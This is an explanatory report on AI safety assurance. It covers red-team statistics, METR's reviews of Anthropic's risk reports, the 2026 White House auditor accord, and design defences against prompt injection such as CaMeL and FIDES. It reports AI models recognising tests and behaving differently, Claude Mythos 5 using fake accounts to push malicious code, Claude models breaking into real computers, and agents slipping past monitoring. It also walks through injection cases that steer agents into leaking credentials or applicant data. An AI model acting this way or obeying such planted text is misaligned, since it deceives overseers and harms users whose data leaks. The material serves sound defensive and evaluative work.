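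One criticism of OpenAI is that the list names types of control without stating how strong they must be, so it is hardly a standard. The company had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it.

A clearer clause would have avoided the argument. OpenAI could have promised, for instance, to stop all training and internal use of a possibly Critical model until an outside team had spent 30 days trying and failing to get the model out of its test environment. That rule might be too strict or test the wrong thing, but everybody would know whether the company had followed it.

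OpenAI might not be fined even for a clear breach of the halt clause, because California penalises companies for breaking the framework they publish under SB 53, and OpenAI's has no such clause. The state could still act if OpenAI made false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would have to prove that a statement was false, and few statements in either framework are precise enough for that.

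## Red-team reports: what a passed test shows

Under most safety frameworks, a company decides whether to release a model partly on the results of tests, including red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. One successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a test in which every attack fails is much harder to interpret. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and real attackers' attempts aren't independent. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk from misalignment. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly for a reason that will stop applying as models improve.

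### How a pre-release test runs

The details vary, but a typical exercise goes roughly like this:

1. The company chooses a threat model and decides what counts as a failure, such as usable instructions for a weapon.
2. It gives the testers access. They may be employees or outside specialists, and they usually reach the model through an API, the interface that other programs use.
3. The testers attack the model for some days or weeks and record what worked.
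4. The company retrains the model or adds filters to block those attacks.
5. It publishes a summary, often in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

A short summary of a red-team test can leave out details that change what the result means, such as whether the model's safeguards were on. Testers often switch them off to measure what the model can do, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for tests of hacking ability. Those tests don't show how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, while tests with the safeguards on don't show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

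Step 4 also means that the released model may differ from the one the testers attacked. A filter might block the exact prompts they used and miss close variants. The firms that scan online shops for the card industry scan again after each fix, but readers of a red-team summary may not learn whether anyone tested the model again after it was fixed.

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, is a useful example because METR (2026) was open about its limits. It measured what the model could do and did not try to jailbreak it, but a reader would have much the same questions:

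| What a reader might ask | What METR published |
|---|---|
| What did the model have to do? | 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and one more open-ended research task |
| What access did METR have? | The API, and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic |
| How long did the testing take? | No figure, though METR wanted more time |
| How many tasks did the model solve? | No figure, but some were tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve |
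| What went wrong? | It sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on the research task |
| Which safeguards were on? | Not mentioned |
| What did METR conclude? | The model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks |

The tasks were too easy for METR to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it also relied on the trend from earlier models and on what Anthropic told it. That is a reasonable way to make a best guess, and METR presented it as one. But Anthropic could have truthfully written "METR tested the model before release", and an auditor could have ticked that off without learning that the tests hadn't established the model's limits.

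METR had more access in an earlier exercise, which included internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers try to jailbreak a model 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if the true rate were 1% or higher, the testers would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

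A quick way to estimate the limit is to divide 3 by the number of failed attempts:

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes this would allow in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A failure rate of up to 1% may be fine if the failure is a rude answer. If the failure is working instructions for a biological weapon, even one success in a million attempts could be too many, and no team of experts can carefully grade the three million conversations needed to test for a rate that low.

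### Attackers who adapt and share

Even the 1% limit holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble the ones the model will face after release. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten ideas. If variations on the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten independent attempts than to 300. With ten, the upper limit is about 26%.

Attackers also refine their prompts based on the model's responses, and there are many attackers. Suppose only one prompt in 100,000 works. A team that tries 300 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of finding one. If 2,000 hobbyists each try 100 different prompts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99999^200,000, or 86%.

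A hobbyist who finds a prompt that works can post it online. It will then work almost every time for anyone who copies it, until the company blocks it, perhaps days or weeks later. One-time login codes failed in a similar way once attackers could use a ready-made service to relay them.

For jailbreaks, it is therefore more useful to know how long a skilled team needs to find a prompt that works widely, and how long that prompt keeps working. The search time can overstate the difficulty, because 1,000 people can put in 1,000 hours in one evening.

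### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 30 of 300 test tasks then provide any information. The chance of a clean result rises from 4.9% to 74%, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to nearly 10%. In practice nobody knows what percentage of tests a model recognises, so testers can't correct for it.

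While the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested.

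The newer models are safer if training explains the improvement, but if they recognised the test, they may be no safer and are harder to evaluate. Testers could help distinguish these explanations by giving the models tasks copied from real work, with as few signs of a test as possible. If the newer models still behaved better, training would be likely to explain more of the improvement.

A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. When Claude models broke into real computers during tests arranged by Anthropic, their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may see no harm in an attack. Anthropic considers the mix-up only a partial explanation and also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

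In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July (ai.rud.is review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

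Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The most important ones are roughly these:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without being noticed.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour across the board, is very unlikely.
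- If such hidden misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic bases the third claim partly on tests of how its models behave, so the claim is less reliable if models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a pilot review a year earlier, METR also got written answers and interviews with staff, according to its *Review of the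 Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason gives less reassurance as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. To see why the second point matters, suppose a company's methods find "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially puts the chance of high risk at 10% should lower it only to 8.6% after seeing that finding. If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same finding should lower it to 1.2%.

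The public had even less evidence than METR, because Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but doing so made its safeguards look better. It helps that METR could say the missing examples were unfavorable, though readers still can't judge them for themselves.

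In a May review, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's previous claim that the risk from automated research was very low, but criticised the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

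METR got much deeper access for its next review of the research section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers could see less of the evidence this time. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if the evidence describes how to speed up AI research. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,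 so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

### What red-teaming is good for

Red-teaming finds real flaws, and companies act on them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies treated inconclusive results as a reason for caution, which is probably the best way to use them.

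Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. While assembling records for METR in August 2026, Anthropic found that the search it had relied on to disclose Claude's three break-ins had missed a set of tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the earlier search, although it depends on Claude correctly judging the behaviour of Claude models.

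Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testers have not checked this claim.

For many behaviours, tests are also the only evidence anyone has. The developers of seL4 could prove that their kernel keeps programs apart because they could define that exactly. Nobody has defined "helps with a weapon" as exactly, or can work out from a model's weights how it will answer every possible request. If companies stopped red-teaming because a pass proves so little, they would know even less about their models.

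### What a stronger report would contain

A company that wants to claim more than "we tested the model" would need to publish:

- the exact claim, and the result that would have counted as a failure, both fixed before testing began
- which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, and what changed before release
- how many testers took part, how experienced they were, and how many hours they spent
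- the total number of attempts, distinct approaches and successes
- what the testers did to find out whether the model recognised the tests
- which attacks worked, how the company fixed them, and whether the same testers then tried to get around the fixes
- what the company withheld, and whether the conclusions depend on it

It would also help to test the testers, as Rahaman and colleagues did with the card industry's scanning services. An AI company could train a few versions of a model with hidden weaknesses and mix them in with the real one. If the testers find 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, their failure to find any in the real model means something. If they find four, it means very little. (Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so even 18 out of 20 could be flattering.)

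Suppose a company reported that 40 experienced attackers had spent 2,000 hours testing the released version with every safeguard on. They found three jailbreaks that worked widely, the company blocked all three, and the same people failed to get around the fixes in another 500 hours. That wouldn't rule out a fourth jailbreak, but an outside assessor could check every part of the report.

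## Outside auditors for AI companies: the White House accord of 2026

METR could review Anthropic's internal risk report only because Anthropic agreed to share it. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and in December they agreed to hire one by the end of the year. Their agreement does not specify what standard the auditors will use, how much they may see, or what happens if a company does badly. Researchers had already published audit designs that specify these things, and the designs help show how much an audit under the accord could establish.

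### What the companies signed

President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September with six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to a series of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments.

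Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the main clauses. Each company promises to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into computer systems
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed
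3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The first dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

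- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form its monitoring team, hire its auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord.

Outsiders should be able to check most of these steps, such as whether a company has an auditor by New Year. That is an improvement on promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had tested any controls.

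The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. The board reviews are due the same day as the standards, so some committees may meet before their auditor has found anything useful.

### What the accord leaves open

The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a company builds a filter to stop casual misuse and a skilled attacker gets past it in an afternoon, the filter is still operating as intended. SOC 2 audits have a similar weakness, because the supplier chooses its own controls.

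The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might also assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who can be an auditor, but the criticism is correct.

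The accord also doesn't set a minimum level of access for auditors. An auditor might get the model's internals and interviews with staff, or just a slide presentation. The reports go to the board committee, and nobody has to publish them. December's schedule has no date for completing an audit.

If the auditor finds a serious problem, the company is supposed to fix it, but the accord sets no penalty if it doesn't. The task force could apply pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the administration would be judging some of its own supporters. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025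 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published a much more detailed plan eight months before the accord. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that a reader can tell how far to trust an audit's conclusion:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What a favourable result would tell a reader | What the audit could miss |
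|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own procedures, in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
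| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

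Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by about mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps by late 2027. The last two dates assumed that heavy investment would start soon.

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 in June, which relied mostly on the API, was roughly an AAL-1 exercise.

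The main advance at AAL-2 is that auditors rely much less on what the company tells them. They rerun some of its tests, compare its written policies with what staff say in interviews, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The interviews could matter a great deal. In September, according to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before one of those models broke into Hugging Face. An auditor with only API access would not have heard about those concerns.

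It also matters who picks the sample. Suppose a company ran 200 tests and misreported ten of them. An auditor who reruns 20 randomly chosen tests has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all ten. Even a random sample of 20 has only a 10% chance of including the misreported test if there is just one.

Brundage and colleagues also describe several ways an audit can mislead people about a company even if it is accurate about the part it covers. The auditor may examine the flagship product while staff use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. It may secure its public service well but store the model weights badly. Heartland's assessors may have missed the flawed web form for a similar reason. The proposal therefore has auditors look at the whole company,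 state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and withdraw the conclusion when an assumption stops being true.

The independence rules also get stricter with each level. At AAL-1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also need income from other sources, and people must wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, which removes the incentive that made card-industry scanners lenient. The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", like the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

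Deep access creates a security risk because an auditor who can reach the weights could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work under supervision on the company's premises, or in sealed computing environments that hide each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried such an environment by January, but only with small systems that no customer used.

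Several contributors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments or insure AI products, including METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They know the work well, and some of their employers would benefit if companies bought more of it.

### Did the company follow its own rules?

A narrower check covers only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42 had already committed to outside compliance reviews.

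They describe three versions, of which the first two are:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A "Big Four" accounting firm, such as KPMG | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm, such as METR |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts and the like | Internal reports and staff interviews as well |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn the framework into a short list of controls and check each one |
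| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result |
| If the company has not complied | No delay to anything | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months |

The third, comprehensive version adds technical evidence, such as code and monitoring systems, and publishes a summary of the findings.

The public learns almost nothing from the minimalist review, because a company could publish the sentence "An independent firm has reviewed our compliance" whether it passed or failed. The review might still help the board if the board sees the result. The accord would allow a review much like this one, provided that the auditor examines the documents and also checks whether the controls work.

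The ambitious version would catch simple failures. For example, a reviewer with xAI's framework and a list of its releases could have noticed within minutes that Grok 4's model card was missing.

An outside review would do less for a vague promise. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews can become "mere box-ticking exercises" when a commitment is so loose that a wide range of behaviour would satisfy it. In the argument over whether OpenAI halted the development of Astra, for example, a reviewer could have established what OpenAI stopped and when, but would still have had to guess what "halt further development" requires. The researchers suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check. Publishing that list would be useful even if the rest of the review stayed secret, because it would give the company a reason to write clearer promises.

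No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. Accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and keep secrets, but have little experience with advanced AI. Evaluation firms understand advanced AI, but they are small and have little experience with compliance reviews or confidentiality. The accord lets a company hire an "auditor or evaluator", so the company may hire a firm with only half of the necessary skills.

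Products are appearing anyway. Desai describes a new one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The division of labour is sensible, but the product checks agents that businesses buy and was not designed to find out whether a developer's unreleased model is dangerous.

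### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found four elements that these systems need:

- a body in charge with enough authority, money and expertise
- security requirements
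- a way to verify compliance, such as audits
- enforcement, such as fines or the loss of a benefit

Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and more security gaps remained. The Office of Personnel Management, where nobody had to act on the auditors' findings, fits that pattern.

The accord has a task force and a promise of auditors. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and enforcement is missing.

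The RAND researchers then sketched four models for AI security and rated each one:

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards under a new law, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell AI to federal agencies, run as an extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
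| Self-regulation, with government help on standards and intelligence | Low | Low | Low |

The accord falls somewhere between the last two. It calls for outside audits, as RAND's consortium would, but it has no certification that a company could lose by doing badly. The consortium would also list certified companies in a public registry and disclose when one failed to comply.

These ratings are judgements based on case studies, interviews and earlier research, not measurements of how many thefts each model would prevent. The first row looks good partly because of the assumption that the government would write strict rules and hire enough people to enforce them. FedRAMP approved a Microsoft cloud that its own reviewers could not fully assess, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

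Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be justified if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if the danger is smaller. By that reasoning, the signatories chose a weak model for the risk that some of them describe. Amodei has called for laws that go much further.

### State laws, an industry body and an unpublished federal test

State law doesn't currently fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their work with third parties, but not to hire an auditor. Duball writes that state legislatures remain active but are focusing on chatbots and automated decisions. The administration opposes a patchwork of state rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites an order Trump signed in December 2025 to protect AI companies from such rules.

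An industry body could at least give the auditors a common standard, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that they will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group. Trump also said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. As reported, neither plan makes anyone responsible for approving auditors or checking their work.

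The public can't judge the federal government's own arrangement for testing models. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked Trump to publish that framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, because a company could train its model to pass them. There seems to be less reason to hide which risks the government tests for, or what it does with a bad result.

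### Is a weak audit better than none?

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and there is a decent argument for starting even if the first audits are poor. Auditors learn by doing audits, evaluation firms will struggle to hire and train people until somebody pays for the work, and AI companies have to learn how to share secrets safely. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that access can improve, since METR got much deeper access in November than in October.

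Audits can also help before anyone writes a report, as Anthropic found while preparing for METR. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management. (They may also keep quiet, for fear of retaliation or because their pay depends on a successful release.)

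The accord leaves room for stronger rules, saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Lawmakers who had seen two years of audits would know better what to require.

The case against the audit is that people may trust it more than they should. By January, all six companies may be able to say truthfully that they have an independent safety auditor. A customer or a member of Congress could easily take that to mean that the auditor has found the models safe. Heartland's customers had no way to see the limits of its clean reports, and Delve's clients are now finding out how reliable theirs were. A weak audit could also delay a strong one if politicians conclude that the problem is under control. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom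 Duball quotes, argues that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured them for AI. Much depends on whether readers can tell a weak audit from a strong one. If an auditor writes "three weeks, API access only, no evidence of this particular danger" in an AAL-1 report, the auditor gains experience and hardly anyone is misled. The same audit does much more harm if the public hears only that the company passed.

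A company could remove most of the ambiguity without waiting for the White House by publishing the terms of its contract when it hires its auditor: the claims the auditor will test, the systems and staff the auditor can reach, how much the company pays, who can edit or block the report, and when the report is due. These terms would reveal nothing useful to a thief or a competitor. Outsiders could then compare the six contracts in January and see which companies had hired their auditors to look for problems.

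## Design guarantees for AI: prompt injection and provable safety

An audit showing that a company's filters stop 99% of attacks doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail. Engineers can now offer stronger assurance against prompt injection, a common attack on AI agents, by building the software around a model so that an attacker's text cannot start an action the user never asked for. Microsoft released experimental versions of this in 2026. Other researchers hoped to go much further and prove that a powerful AI system will not cause harm. A £59 million British programme began with that hope but now concentrates on proving that ordinary software is secure.

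### Why agents follow a stranger's instructions

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as the ability to read files or send email. The model receives the user's request and the tools' output as one stream of text. Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell which parts of that text are instructions.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a software project with an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file. An attacker files a plausible report and adds a note that imitates a system message, with instructions to open a file of secret credentials and post the contents as a public reply. A person would see a bug report with a strange footer, but the agent may follow the instructions.

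To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside material, filter out suspicious instructions before the model reads them, mark the outside text, or repeat the user's request after it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. They make attacks less likely to work, but an attacker can try many wordings with almost no effort. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes a well-known list of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

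### How CaMeL handles an email request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which assumes that attackers will sometimes fool a model and limits what they gain when they do. CaMeL builds on a two-model design that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting".

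A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```python
notes = read_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
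```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe what happens next:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planner.
2. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and answers the two questions. It has no tools, so it can only fill in a value.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value that comes from the notes keeps the notes' tags.
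4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the call and the tags and then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker can edit the meeting notes, and the policy allows documents to be sent only to people who already have permission to read them.

| What the attacker adds to the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| An order to forward the user's password-reset emails | Nothing, because no line of the program forwards email |
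| A false address for Bob | The quarantined model may return it, but the policy refuses to send the document there |
| A false claim that Bob wanted another document, which he may read | Bob gets the wrong document |

Willison's original design would have stopped the forwarding but not the false address, so CaMeL adds the tags and policies. The combined design guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan and that no tool call goes ahead if it breaks a policy. Outside text may still influence which branch of the program runs, but only among branches that the planner wrote.

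### What the protection costs and what it misses

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL was much more secure than marking outside text or repeating the request, with a comparatively small drop in tasks completed. They also ran a known attack on a group of CaMeL agents five times. The attack failed every time, and the agents still answered every legitimate query correctly.

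Five failed attacks would prove little on their own, because by the arithmetic used for red-team tests they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. The design is better evidence, because the attack needed the agent to query a private database, and text from a public database could not add that query to the program.

Running a second model adds overhead. The planner also doesn't read outside text, so it can't write a useful program for a request like "do whatever my manager's email asks". Somebody has to write a sensible policy for each important tool.

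CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, which can waste work. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might complete a long investigation before detecting that the plan has no approval step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a standard tool called a model checker examines every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Because it handles loops conservatively, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

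CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, that text goes straight to the planner.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a subtler gap, in which information leaks through a line that doesn't run. For example, a program might add "urgent" to a public message only if a private report mentions a lawsuit. If the report doesn't mention one, the program skips that line and the message carries no tag from the report. But anyone who knows the program can tell from the missing word that the report mentions no lawsuit. A single yes-or-no leak like this is normal for such systems, but it shows that the tags don't track everything. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and the CaMeL paper calls such formal work a "crucial direction".

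### Agents that give orders to other agents

Companies increasingly use one agent to assign work to several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in this setup even if every agent runs CaMeL.

The researchers set up a coordinator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. They hid an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outside address. The user then asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack.

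The database agent and the coordinator both treated the hidden instruction as data, so their programs didn't change. The coordinator then told the notification agent to send Julie the summary, which it pasted into the message. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and added a line that emailed the details to the attacker.

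The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving planner sees "send this value to Julie" but can't see the value. They tested it with five models:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

A low failure rate can hide a flaw that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. A red team that saw only the 0.2% failure rate might have concluded that using CaMeL in each agent was nearly good enough, but the researchers knew exactly how to get past it. They also showed that, under a mild assumption, any system of this kind with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data violates their definition of security.

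Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest with the strongest models and tends to shrink as models improve. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so they tested only whether attackers could change a plan, not whether attackers could corrupt the data in it.

### Which products use these designs

In May 2026, Microsoft added its version, FIDES, as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. Developers can hide untrusted text from the main model, as CaMeL does, or let the model read it and restrict what the agent may do afterwards.

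With the second setting, the bug report from earlier might completely fool the model. But when the agent opens the credentials file, the software marks everything that follows as private. If the agent then tries to post a public comment, the software blocks it because private information may not go to a public place, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

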